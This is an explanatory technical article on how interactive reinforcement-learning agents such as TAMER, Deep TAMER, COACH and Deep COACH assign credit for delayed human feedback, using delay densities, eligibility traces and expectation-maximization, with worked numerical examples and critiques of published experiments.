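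Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on computed feedback, which had no delay. Comparing these agents with the ones people trained can't isolate the effect of delay either, because the computed feedback was also free of human error and more consistent. A more recent experiment by Zhu and colleagues varied the delay while keeping the amount of data equal. The agent learned less from later responses, but those responses were takeovers by a simulated expert, not ratings.

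An easy but partial test would be to record a training session and process the same signals twice, once matching each signal to the action under way and once correcting for the delay. This would show how much the two sets of labels differ, but not how training would have gone with different labels, because the agent would have behaved differently and the trainer would have responded to that behavior instead. Measuring the full harm to training requires separate sessions in which people teach otherwise identical agents, some with the correction and some without it.

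## How does spreading credit over a delay distribution work?

A learner with a rough estimate of the delay in a trainer's signals can divide each signal among the actions she may have been judging. Knox and Stone wrote a second version of TAMER that does this for tasks whose time steps pass too quickly for a trainer to label individually. They put the threshold at roughly one time step per second in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010).

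### From a key press to a change in the model

The method assumes that each signal has exactly one target action. The designer of the agent chooses a probability density f for the feedback delay, so that the area under f between two delays is the probability that the true delay lies between them. If a time step began b seconds before the signal arrived and ended e seconds before it, its credit is

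c = ∫ₑᵇ f(x) dx,

which is the probability that the target action took place during that step. The target must lie in some past step, so the credits for one signal sum to 1.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used Uniform(0.2, 0.6), which makes every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds equally likely. The credit for a step is then the length of time it shares with that window, divided by 0.4 seconds. Steps last about 0.15 seconds, so a signal that arrives exactly as a step ends gives these credits:

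| When the step took place | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

Suppose again that the trainer approves of a push to the right that began 0.6 seconds before her key press registered, and that the car starts a mistaken push to the left just as the key press registers. The push to the right gets a credit of 0.375 and the push to the left gets nothing. The remaining 0.625 goes to the two steps in between, regardless of what the car did during them.

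A real key press usually comes partway through a step. If it comes halfway through, the current step still gets no credit, and the four before it get 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875. However, the published pseudocode checks the clock and the keyboard only once per time step. Taken literally, it treats every press as though it came at the end of the step, which can add as much as 0.15 seconds to the delay.

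The next task is to learn from these credits. Knox and Stone's model is linear, meaning that it describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers called features, φ(s, a), and predicts the trainer's signal by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding up the results:

Ĥ(s, a) = w · φ(s, a).

When a signal h arrives, the learner multiplies the features of each recent pair by that pair's credit and adds them together. It then computes the prediction error δ for this combined list and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

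δ = h − w · Σᵢ cᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

w ← w + α · δ · Σᵢ cᵢ φ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where α is a small number that sets the size of each adjustment. Because the model is linear, the prediction for the combined list equals Σᵢ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ), the average of the separate predictions weighted by credit. That is the signal the learner should expect if it knows only how likely each step is to be the target.

Suppose four different pairs have no features in common, all have an estimate of 0, and α is 0.1. A signal of +1 produces an error of 1, and the estimates rise by 0.0375, 0.0375, 0.025 and 0. If the car had been in the same situation and taken the same action in all four steps, all the credit would have gone to one pair, and its estimate would have risen by 0.1. Mountain Car falls between these cases because each feature is strongest at one combination of position and speed and fades with distance from it, so consecutive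 pushes in the same direction have similar feature values.

Each step's credit depends only on when it happened. After a complaint, a blunder and a sensible action at similar points in the window get the same credit, even if the model already rates one far above the other.

### Choosing the density

Researchers have used quite different densities with this method.

| Density (seconds) | Use | Mean delay | Time steps in the window |
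|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(2.0, 0.28) | Illustration in the first TAMER paper | 0.56 s if it starts at zero | no upper limit |
| Uniform(0.2, 0.6) | Mountain Car | 0.4 s | about 3 |
| Uniform(0.2, 0.8) | The robot Nexi | 0.5 s | 1 or 2 |
| Uniform(0.2, 4) | Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling | 2.1 s | about 76 |

Knox and Stone write that their densities always give zero probability to delays under 0.2 seconds, because people cannot respond that quickly. But a standard gamma density starts at zero, and about 16% of the probability in theirs lies below 0.2 seconds. They don't explain how they would remove that part. Moving the whole curve 0.2 seconds later gives a mean delay of 0.76 seconds, while cutting off the early part and scaling up the rest gives 0.64 seconds. Setting the early part to zero without rescaling would make the credits sum to 0.84, which breaks their rule that the credits sum to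 1.

The choice between moving the curve and cutting and rescaling it would matter in Mountain Car. For a signal at the end of a step, the moved curve would assign 58% of the credit to actions more than 0.6 seconds old, while the cut and rescaled curve would assign them 44%. The choice does not affect the published result because the experiment used the uniform density, which assigns no credit to actions that old.

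The Mountain Car window ends even earlier than Nexi's, so it misses more slow responses. If trainers' delays followed the gamma curve from *Design Principles*, starting at 0.3 seconds, 71% of signals would come too late to give the target action any credit. Pressing repeatedly for emphasis makes this worse. If a trainer first presses 0.6 seconds after a good action began and then every 0.2 seconds, only the first press gives that action any credit.

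Nexi's steps lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, so the window seldom covered more than one action. The method split a signal that arrived half a second after a change of action equally between the old action and the new one. If the signal arrived 0.8 seconds or more after the change, the new action got all the credit, just as in naive timestamp matching, so the density made no difference for much of each step.

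All of these experiments used one density for every trainer. *CHARM* (2025) suggests that a few facts about a trainer would be of little help in choosing a better one. In the study, 46 people gave feedback on a nut assembly task and a coffee preparation task, and the characteristics measured by a questionnaire, including education and experience with robots, correlated only weakly with feedback delay.

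### Deep TAMER

TAMER's linear model works only if someone has chosen features that describe the task well. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced that model in *Deep TAMER* with a neural network that learns from images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which a player moves a bowler up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The agent chose an action about 20 times per second.

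The state consisted of the two latest game images, or 51,200 numbers. Before training, the researchers taught one network to compress such images into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. During training, a small network used those 100 numbers to predict the trainer's signal for each of the four actions. Fixing the compression in advance left far fewer parameters to learn from the trainer's feedback.

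If a time step runs from tₛ to tₑ and a signal arrives at t_f, Deep TAMER gives the pair a weight of

w(tₛ, tₑ, t_f) = ∫ f_delay(x) dx, from x = t_f − tₑ to x = t_f − tₛ.

This is the same quantity as TAMER's credit, but the learner uses it differently. For each combination of a recent pair and a signal, it tries to reduce the loss

ℓ = w(tₛ, tₑ, t_f) · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]².

Deep TAMER's loss compares the prediction for each pair in the window with the whole signal. Suppose the signal is +1 and the current predictions are +2 for one recent pair and 0 for another, with a credit of 0.5 each. The weighted average of the predictions is already +1, so TAMER changes nothing. Deep TAMER lowers the first prediction and raises the second, because each differs from +1. Its loss treats the signal as a possible response to either action alone, and does not measure how well the two predictions together account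 for it.

With Uniform(0.2, 4), the window covers 3.8 seconds, or about 76 actions, and each action wholly inside it has a weight of about 0.013. Because these weights are equal, they determine only which actions receive the label, not which of them are more likely targets. Warnell and colleagues give no reason for the four-second limit. It would allow for a trainer who waits a few seconds to see how the ball rolls before she judges the release, but the window also includes a great deal of behavior that she wasn't judging.

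Deep TAMER stores each signal in a feedback replay buffer, along with every state-action pair that has a nonzero weight for it. The network learns from a signal once when it arrives, and every ten time steps it also learns from a sample of stored signals. The trainers gave a signal about every 25 time steps, so 100 steps included roughly four updates from new feedback and ten from the buffer. A 15-minute session produced on the order of 1,000 signals, which is very little data for a neural network. The buffer let the network use each signal repeatedly.

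Replay doesn't improve the credit assignment, though. Each signal's weights are fixed when it arrives, so the network trains on wrong assignments as often as right ones. At one signal every 25 steps, a typical action falls within the windows of about three signals. If two are +1 and one is −1, the loss for that action is smallest when the network predicts +1/3, even if only the −1 was about that action.

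### Labels that add up several signals

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe a third way to use the credits. Each new state-action pair starts with a label of 0. Whenever a signal arrives, the learner multiplies it by each recent pair's credit and adds the result to that pair's label. Once a pair is too old to receive any more credit, it becomes a training example with its final label,

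ĥᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ hⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is the credit that pair i gets for signal j. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, write out the update that follows, in which the learner adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between this label and its prediction for that single pair. Knox and colleagues used summed credits for Nexi as well.

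Adding up signals preserves the emphasis when a trainer presses a key repeatedly. If she presses the positive key three times, the labels of the recent pairs rise by a total of 3. With either of the other two methods, three presses in different time steps are three separate examples of a +1 signal. These examples make the learner approach +1 faster, but they don't indicate that the action was worth more than +1.

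The drawback is that the label also depends on things unrelated to the trainer's opinion. A longer action collects more signals. If a trainer pressed the positive key at a steady rate, one of Nexi's 2.5-second turns would get a label two thirds larger than a 1.5-second move forward, even if the trainer liked both equally. (The robot's credit assigner had two further settings that Knox and colleagues call minor and do not explain, so the actual difference may have been smaller.) Opposite signals also cancel, so a pair that gets equal credit for a +1 and a −1 ends with a label of 0, the same as a pair that nobody judged.

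### What each method learns from the same signals

The alternating agent from the previous section shows how much the results of the three methods can differ. Because three quarters of the signals come one step late, those that arrive during the good action, A, average −0.5 and those that arrive during the bad action, B, average +0.5. This time the learner knows the delay distribution, so it assigns 0.25 of the credit for each signal to the current action and 0.75 to the previous one.

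Under Deep TAMER's loss, the estimate for A settles at the weighted average of the signals that might refer to it:

0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × (+0.5) = +0.25.

The average label now has the right sign but only a quarter of the correct size. The delay has already mixed judgments of A with judgments of B, and the learner mixes them again when it spreads each signal over both actions. Summing the credits gives the same average label, +0.25, if the trainer presses once for each action, and +0.5 if she presses twice.

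TAMER's combined prediction has to match the average signal in both situations. During A, the current action is A and the previous one was B; during B it is the other way round. This gives two equations:

0.25 Ĥ(A) + 0.75 Ĥ(B) = −0.5

0.75 Ĥ(A) + 0.25 Ĥ(B) = +0.5.

Their only solution is Ĥ(A) = +1 and Ĥ(B) = −1, which are the trainer's actual judgments.

| Method | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
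|---|---|---|
| Naive timestamp matching | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Deep TAMER's separate comparisons | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Summed credits, one signal per action | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| TAMER's combined prediction | +1 | −1 |

The combined prediction works like finding the prices of apples and pears from two shopping receipts that show the quantities and the total, but not the individual prices. Neither receipt is enough alone, but two with different quantities determine both prices. The totals correspond to the average signals, and the quantities to the credits.

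Equal credits do not let the learner separate A from B. If it gives 0.5 to each of the last two actions, it predicts 0.5 Ĥ(A) + 0.5 Ĥ(B) on every step, while the signals average 0 overall. Any two estimates that add up to zero fit equally well, including a pair with the signs reversed. If both estimates start at 0, learning does not systematically move them apart. The other two methods also give 0 for both actions, so they do not separate A from B either.

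A change in the agent's behavior can provide the missing information. If the agent sometimes takes A twice in a row, a signal that arrives during the second A is always +1, and all its credit goes to A. With enough of these repeats, TAMER's combined prediction can settle at +1 for A and −1 for B even with equal credits. The other methods improve too, but their estimates still blend these clear signals with signals whose credit is split between A and B.

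A wider window blurs the values of neighboring actions more. Suppose the agent chooses every action at random, so neighboring actions carry no information about each other. Deep TAMER's loss then shrinks the gap between a good and a bad action to Σₖ cₖ p(k) of its true size, where cₖ is the credit for an action k steps back and p(k) is the true probability of that delay. With the Mountain Car credits and true delays that match them, about 0.34 of the gap remains. With 76 equal weights, only 1/76 remains, even if the trainer always responds after the same delay within the window. Agents don't choose at random twenty times per second, and a run of similar actions loses much less, but a wide window still makes it harder to learn the value of a single brief action.

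TAMER's combined prediction relies more heavily on the assumed density being right. If the learner swapped the two probabilities, the combined prediction would settle at −1 for A and +1 for B, while Deep TAMER's loss would give −0.25 and +0.25, which are smaller errors. If the learner assumed 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.25 and 0.75, the combined prediction would overestimate A at +2.5, while Deep TAMER's loss would give +0.1. Both have the right sign, but the combined prediction also magnifies random variation in the signals as the assumed credits approach equality. When the density is only a guess, Deep TAMER's blurred estimate can be safer.

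The advantage of the combined prediction also takes time to appear. Starting from estimates of 0, all three methods respond to the first signal by raising or lowering each pair's estimate in proportion to its credit. They diverge only once the predictions are large enough to affect the error. In the alternating example, with α at 0.1, the estimate for A after ten rounds of A and B would be roughly +0.2 on average under both TAMER and Deep TAMER's loss. After a hundred rounds, it would be about +0.9 under TAMER but still near +0.25 under Deep TAMER's loss. Knox and Stone expect a short training session with small adjustments to leave the model's estimates well short of the trainer's true values.

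The type of model doesn't determine which of these methods to use. A neural network could also learn from combined predictions by averaging its outputs over the window and comparing the average with the signal.

### Evidence from Mountain Car and Bowling

Each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers taught three agents for twenty episodes, and Knox and Stone counted the first agent as practice. They compared the TAMER agents with two conventional agents that used a method called Sarsa(λ), one tuned for the best total reward over three episodes and the other for the best total over twenty. The TAMER agents consistently outperformed the agent tuned for three episodes. They outperformed the agent tuned for twenty during the first five episodes, and then performed about as well as it did.

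Results varied considerably between trainers. The five most successful trainers produced agents that beat both Sarsa agents throughout, while the five least successful produced agents that did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for twenty episodes. The four people without a computer science background did at least as well as the others. Every agent used the same window, so slow responses may explain some of the weaker results, but there is no way to tell without the trainers' reaction times.

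These results don't show that spreading the credit was necessary, because naive timestamp matching would still label many actions correctly when the car pushes the same way for a second or more.

For Bowling, nine people each practiced giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a Deep TAMER agent for 15. After seven minutes of training, the agents' average score had passed the trainers' average, and by the end it had passed a professional game tester's. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes.

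That result is striking for a method that spreads each signal evenly over 76 actions. The game probably helps, because only a few choices affect each ball (where the bowler stands, when the ball leaves and how it spins). Much of the misplaced credit therefore goes to actions that change nothing. A task in which every twentieth of a second mattered would be a harder test.

Five other people trained original TAMER agents on the same images, and the agents failed to learn. Warnell and colleagues think this was probably because a linear model can't extract useful information from raw pixels. Deep TAMER also had a different loss and a replay buffer, so the comparison can't show whether it used credit better or worse than TAMER did. The researchers didn't test other delay densities or a version without the weights. The method has still become a standard example. CREW's *Algorithm Example*, in a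 research platform's documentation, presents Deep TAMER with the same mapping from each signal to a window of state-action pairs.

Knox and Stone's first paper doesn't test the credit assigner separately either. For their 2014 article, they reused the 19 trainers' recordings to fit new human reward models, going through each recording 100 times. They used summed credits throughout because they were studying how far ahead an agent should plan, though they could have fitted the same signals with different assumptions about delay.

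*Agent TAMER* (Olayinka, Muslimani and Taylor, 2021), a small student project on Mountain Car, varied the width of the window. An already trained program took the place of the human trainer and gave feedback every 25 steps, which the learner spread over a chosen number of recent steps. Crediting one step worked best, windows of up to five steps did about as well, and wider windows did worse.

The simulated trainer gave feedback without delay, however, so the latest action was always the right one to credit. The project therefore measured how much a needlessly wide window hurts performance, but couldn't show how much a suitable one helps when feedback is late. Even the size of that harm is uncertain, because the car's final time to reach the goal differed by about 30 time steps between the narrowest and widest windows, while apparently identical settings gave about 114 steps in one comparison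 and more than 135 in another. Olayinka and colleagues suggest that the settings interact, although ordinary variation between runs would explain the discrepancy just as well.

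## How do eligibility traces assign credit for delayed feedback?

TAMER has to keep a log of recent state-action pairs so that it can divide each signal among them, whereas an eligibility trace needs only a single running record. At every time step, the learner multiplies the whole record by a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, then adds an entry for the latest action. An action taken k steps ago therefore has weight λᵏ. When a signal arrives, the learner applies it to the whole record at once, and the most recent actions get the most credit.

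Traces are older than interactive shaping. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, taught a program to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart. The program received a failure signal only when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. The signal came without delay, but the pushes that caused the failure could have come much earlier, so the trace spread the blame over them.

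When a trainer presses a key late, the judged action is recent, but it isn't clear which action it was. An eligibility trace can help assign credit if it leaves out actions too recent for the trainer to have reacted to.

### Real-time COACH, step by step

MacGlashan and colleagues made that change in Real-time COACH, the version of their algorithm for agents that act many times per second. COACH has no human reward model. It treats a signal as the trainer's opinion of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's usual behavior, and it changes the policy directly. The policy has adjustable parameters θ (theta), which determine the probability π(s, a) of each action in each state. On every time step t, the algorithm does the following:

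1. It picks an action aₜ at random according to those probabilities and carries it out.
2. It adds up any signals that have arrived into a total h and notes which trace the trainer chose.
3. It updates every trace e: e ← λe + ∇π(s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}) / π(s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}).
4. It updates the policy with the chosen trace: θ ← θ + α · h · e, where α sets the size of the adjustment.

The fraction in step 3 is the policy-gradient term. Changing θ in the direction ∇π makes that action more likely in that state. Dividing by π compensates for common actions entering the trace more often. Suppose a robot has five equally likely actions, with one adjustable preference for each, and drives forward. Under the standard softmax formula for turning preferences into probabilities, the term is +0.8 for forward and −0.2 for each of the other four. A positive signal then makes forward more likely and the other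 four less likely, and a negative signal does the reverse.

The subscript t − d means that the learner adds the action from d steps ago to the trace instead of the latest one, so the latest d actions get no credit. An action k steps old has a weight of λ^(k−d) if k is at least d, and 0 otherwise. When no signal arrives, h is 0 and the policy stays the same, but the trace keeps decaying.

MacGlashan and colleagues also argue that COACH's basic update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. Their argument requires each signal to equal, on average, the long-run reward expected from taking the action it is paired with and then following the policy. The trainer may add or subtract any amount that depends only on the state. For example, subtracting the policy's average in that state gives the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the agent's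 usual behavior there. A late signal paired with the wrong action doesn't meet the condition. The argument also doesn't cover the shift and the traces, which are practical additions.

### The settings in seconds

For the TurtleBot, which ran in 33-millisecond time steps, the researchers set d to 6, a shift of 0.198 seconds. They used two traces, with λ = 0.95 for signals of +1 and −1 and λ = 0.9999 for signals of +4. A trace loses half its weight in ln 0.5 / ln λ steps, which is about 0.45 seconds for the first and 229 seconds for the second.

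| Time before the signal | Weight, λ = 0.95 | Weight, λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 s | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 s | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 s | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
| 1 s | 0.29 | above 0.99 |
| 5 s | below 0.001 | 0.99 |
| 2 minutes | 0 | 0.70 |

The trainer's choice of button determined the trace, so it set both how strong a reward was and how far back it reached. She could praise a brief action more strongly by pressing +1 several times, but she had no button for punishing a long sequence.

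Over a long history, the weights in a trace add up to 1/(1 − λ) rather than 1. That sum is 20 for the short trace and 10,000 for the long one. TAMER divides one signal among several actions, whereas a trace applies the whole signal to one action and large fractions to others. A smaller α can offset a factor of 20, but the published algorithm uses the same α for both traces. After two minutes of training, one press of +4 would apply about 600 times as much total credit as one press of +1.

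### The trace as a delay distribution

Dividing the weights by their sum gives

p(k) = (1 − λ) · λ^(k−d), for k ≥ d.

This is a shifted geometric distribution. It describes a trainer who never responds in fewer than d steps and who, from then on, has the same chance of responding on each step if she hasn't already. The mean delay is d + λ/(1 − λ) steps. With the TurtleBot's short trace, that is 25 steps, or about 0.83 seconds.

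That mean is close to the 0.86 seconds of the gamma distribution in *Design Principles*, if the gamma starts at 0.3 seconds. The shapes differ considerably, though:

| Feedback delay | Share under the TurtleBot's short trace | Share under the gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 s | 27% | 5% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 s | 34% | 48% |
| 0.8 to 1.6 s | 28% | 41% |
| Over 1.6 s | 11% | 5% |

The gamma distribution rises to a peak at 0.58 seconds and then falls. The eligibility trace is highest at the shortest delay it allows, so it gives the most credit to an action so recent that only an exceptionally fast trainer could have judged it. However, the trace has a long tail. It gives nearly 40% of its credit to actions more than 0.8 seconds old, while the uniform window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds gives them none.

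A learner could get a rounder peak by feeding one trace into a second. An action j steps past the shift would then have a weight of (j + 1)λʲ, the discrete counterpart of a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2. The learner would still need to store only the two traces and the last few actions.

### What the shift corrects

In the earlier example of an agent that alternates between a good action A and a bad action B, the signals that arrive during A average −0.5 and those that arrive during B average +0.5. Consider only how much credit each action collects, leaving aside how the policy would change. Without a shift, one instance of A gets −0.5 from the signal that arrives during it, +0.5λ from the next signal, −0.5λ² from the one after that, and so on:

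−0.5 + 0.5λ − 0.5λ² + … = −0.5/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.95, the total is about −0.26. The trace has halved the error, but no value of λ below 1 makes the total positive. With a shift of one step, A enters the trace just in time for the signals that arrive during B, and its total becomes

+0.5 − 0.5λ + 0.5λ² − … = +0.5/(1 + λ).

B gets the opposite amount in both cases. The trace smooths the credit, and the shift corrects its sign. A shift of two steps would make the sign wrong again.

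The trace is more useful when behavior changes less often. If the agent performs six good steps and then six bad ones, and the trainer always responds three steps late, naive timestamp matching gives good and bad steps alike an average label of 0. With λ = 0.8 and no shift, each good step collects about +1.26 and each bad step −1.26, out of a possible 5, because the trace reaches back to the steps the trainer meant. Adding a three-step shift reduces this to about 1.10, since the trace then starts at the step the trainer meant and continues to older ones the trainer didn't mean. A designer who combines a trace with a shift should therefore set the shift near the shortest likely delay, not the average. The TurtleBot's shift of 0.198 seconds is consistent with this advice.

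COACH can tolerate shrunken credit better than a learner that needs accurate estimates of the trainer's judgments. As long as an action's net credit stays positive, the updates make it more likely on average. But the remaining credit pushes in both directions, which makes individual updates noisier.

### Reaction time and long sequences

An eligibility trace can account for the trainer's reaction time if it fades within a second or two. To apply one reward to a whole series of actions, it has to last as long as the series. Because these uses need traces of different lengths, Real-time COACH has more than one.

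MacGlashan and colleagues tested a trace with a simulated trainer on an 8-by-5 grid. The agent earned +5 for reaching a goal at the other end of its starting row, lost 1 for entering any of the six squares between, and received nothing for other moves. COACH performed poorly with λ = 0, but with λ = 0.9 it learned to behave reasonably, though more slowly than Q-learning. The researchers say this helps justify using traces for delayed feedback.

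However, the simulated trainer had no reaction time. The shortest safe route takes nine moves, and only the last one earns a reward. With λ = 0.9, the first move gets 43% of the credit that the last one gets, whereas with λ = 0 it gets none. The experiment supports using a trace to assign credit across a long sequence of moves, but it doesn't test whether a trace can correct for slow reactions.

The TurtleBot's +4 button had the same purpose. When the robot reached the cylinder after a five-second approach, every action it had taken on the way kept more than 98% of its weight. But the published algorithm never clears a trace, so the reward would also have reached most of the robot's earlier actions in the session, including mistakes that the trainer had already punished. MacGlashan and colleagues don't discuss this effect, which may have done little harm because the robot had already learned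 to follow the ball and spent much of its time doing so.

### Five behaviors on the TurtleBot

The trainer taught the robot five behaviors, using the same settings for all of them:

- **Push–pull:** approach the pink ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- **Hide:** back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- **Ball following:** drive to the ball.
- **Alternate:** go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
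- **Cylinder navigation:** drive to the cylinder.

COACH learned each of the five behaviors in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer took to check it. TAMER learned the first three but failed at the last two, which the trainer taught by combining simpler behaviors.

These results are impressive for a robot that makes 30 decisions per second, but they don't show that a shifted trace handles reaction time better than TAMER's window does. The first three behaviors come closest to testing that, and both methods learned them. TAMER failed at cylinder navigation, but that task involved a reward for a long sequence, not a slow reaction.

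TAMER failed the alternating task because it forgot, and MacGlashan and colleagues built a separate test to show how. They taught the robot to stay still near the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. The reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for moving. This would happen even if every signal were credited to the right action. COACH avoids this problem because a positive signal always strengthens the action it is credited to.

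The trainer, a co-author, also knew how COACH worked, and the results are qualitative. The researchers could have tested how much the handling of delay mattered by running COACH with d set to 0, or with TAMER's window instead of its trace, and keeping everything else the same.

### Deep COACH

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to a neural network that learned from Minecraft images. Training a network takes many updates, so they wanted to reuse each feedback signal, as Deep TAMER does. A single continuous trace doesn't allow this, because it blends all past actions and its entries become outdated as the policy changes.

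Deep COACH instead stores state-action pairs and computes traces from them later. It collects the pairs, already shifted by d steps, until the trainer gives a signal. It then saves the signal and up to ten of the most recent pairs as one window, and starts a new window. To update the policy, it draws 16 windows at random, computes a trace for each, multiplies each trace by its window's signal, and applies the average.

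The policy has usually changed since the agent took those actions, so the algorithm multiplies each entry by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. If the probability has risen from 0.4 to 0.8, the entry counts double. The theory behind this correction assumes that the agent picks actions at random, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable one. Arumugam and colleagues accepted the mismatch because an agent that keeps switching actions is hard to judge. Switching less often also reduces the number of times a late signal can reach the wrong action.

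Arumugam and colleagues set d to 1 and λ to 0.35. The most recent eligible action gets about 65% of the credit, the one before it 23%, and the next 8%, so the limit of ten pairs has little effect. They describe one time step as just over a second, but elsewhere say that they slowed the game to four actions per second. The longer step fits their training times better, since sessions of hundreds of steps took 10 to 15 minutes. It would also make the shift long enough to cover most reactions.

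If a new window starts after every signal, each action gets credit from at most one signal. This prevents two signals from pulling the same action in opposite directions, but it causes trouble when a trainer presses repeatedly for emphasis. If she presses on two consecutive steps, the second window contains only the pair after the action she probably meant.

Two of the paper's authors trained the agents, giving fewer than a hundred feedback signals per task. In one task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room, and both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned to do this consistently within a few episodes. In the other, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned to patrol regularly with occasional lapses, while Deep TAMER went around but stopped often. The original COACH, with a linear policy, did poorly at both tasks.

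Deep TAMER spread each feedback signal evenly over actions from 0.2 to 2 seconds old. When signals came close together, their windows overlapped, and the agent sometimes got stuck turning left and right in a loop. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the loop to the overlap combined with the opposing turns. Spreading the credit plausibly caused this failure, but the researchers ran only five trials of the first task and three of the second, and did not try Deep TAMER with a narrower window.

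### Training a prosthetic arm

A trace can also be much too short to cover a person's reaction. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues trained a simulated prosthetic arm to move its elbow and wrist in response to electrical signals from a person's muscles. A user watched the arm on a screen, with the target posture superimposed, and pressed keys to approve or disapprove. The learner acted every 5 milliseconds and used λ = 0.3, so a trace lost more than 99% of its weight within 20 milliseconds.

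Because these steps are so short compared with human response times, the researchers added a decaying copy of the reward from each key press to the steps that followed. Their printed formula keeps only 1% of the reward from one step to the next, which would make it negligible after about 10 milliseconds. If they meant that the reward loses 1% per step, it would halve in about a third of a second. In either case, the extra credit goes to actions taken after the key press, which the trainer could not have been reacting to.

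The arm still learned to track its targets most of the time, with less than ten minutes of interaction from the user. This was easier because the target posture changed only every ten seconds. If the arm stays in a good or bad posture for most of that time, a 0.6-second delay affects only about 6% of the signals, and the actions just before and just after a key press are similar.

The learning method could also carry credit backward through its *critic*. An actor-critic method has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a critic, which learns to predict future reward from each state. If approval usually follows a certain posture, the critic learns to predict more reward from that posture, and the actor learns to reach it. COACH has no critic because the trainer's signals take its place, so it depends more on the trace to credit the right actions.

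Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, used a similar method with 13 people and a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot. Participants flexed their wrists to match one of the robot's arms while the other arm learned to mirror it, and in some sessions they also rewarded or punished the robot with key presses. They took about 20 time steps, or 0.66 seconds, to respond with their wrists to the robot's movement. Over 20 steps, the actor's trace, again with λ = 0.3, shrinks to less than a billionth of its original weight.

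The robot did about equally well with and without the participants' feedback. The reward it also received from the environment on every step was enough for this simple task, so the result shows little about whether late feedback reached the right actions. Participants tended to wait until the arm had settled before giving feedback. This makes credit assignment easier because the arm is usually still in the same position when the feedback arrives.

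## Can a learner infer which action was meant?

A learner that spreads credit by timing alone can't use what it already knows about the trainer's preferences. If an agent blunders, then makes a sensible correction, and a complaint arrives shortly afterward, a person reading the record would suspect that the blunder prompted it. A learner can reason the same way if it treats the target action as a *hidden variable*, a fact missing from the record. It can then estimate how probable each candidate action is from the timing of the signal and whether it was positive or negative.

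### Combining timing with the trainer's preferences

Assume that each signal has exactly one target action and that the delay doesn't depend on what the action was or whether the trainer liked it. Let p(k) be the probability of a delay of k time steps, and let P(h | s, a) be the probability that the trainer gives the signal h when she judges the pair (s, a). The probability of receiving h at step t, given that some signal arrives, is then a mixture over the past actions:

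P(h) = Σₖ p(k) · P(h | s_{t−k}, a_{t−k}).

If every signal is +1 or −1, the human reward model gives the probabilities on the right. An average signal of Ĥ(s, a) means that P(+1 | s, a) = (1 + Ĥ(s, a))/2, so an estimate of +0.25 means that 62.5% of the signals about that action are positive.

The learner needs the targets to estimate the trainer's preferences and the delay distribution, but it needs those estimates to work out the targets. *Expectation-maximization*, a standard statistical method for data with missing parts, deals with this by alternating two steps:

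1. Keep the current estimates fixed and compute each recent action's *posterior credit*, the probability that it was the target given the signal: q(k) = p(k) · P(h | s_{t−k}, a_{t−k}) / Σⱼ p(j) · P(h | s_{t−j}, a_{t−j}).
2. Keep these credits fixed and refit the estimates. Ĥ(s, a) becomes the average of the signals, weighted by the credit that each gives to (s, a), and p(k) becomes the average of q(k) over all signals.

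No round can make the recorded signals less probable under the model. If Ĥ is a neural network, refitting it means minimizing Deep TAMER's loss with q(k) in place of the fixed weights.

Take the agent that alternates between a good action A and a bad action B, with 75% of signals arriving one step late. When a positive signal arrives during B, timing alone gives A a credit of 0.75. Suppose the current estimates are +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B, so the model gives a positive signal a probability of 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. The posterior credit for A is

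(0.75 × 0.625) / (0.75 × 0.625 + 0.25 × 0.375) = 0.83.

If the signal had been negative, A's credit would have fallen to 0.64. If the learner keeps the correct delay distribution fixed and repeats both steps over a long record, its estimate for A rises from +0.25 to +0.43 after one round and +0.85 after ten, approaching the true value of +1.

TAMER's combined prediction can reach the same answer without inferring any targets, but in this example it is more sensitive to errors in the assumed delays than the mixture model is. When the learner assumed that 60% of signals were late, the combined prediction overshot to +2.5. Expectation-maximization would still approach +1 because a probability can't exceed 1.

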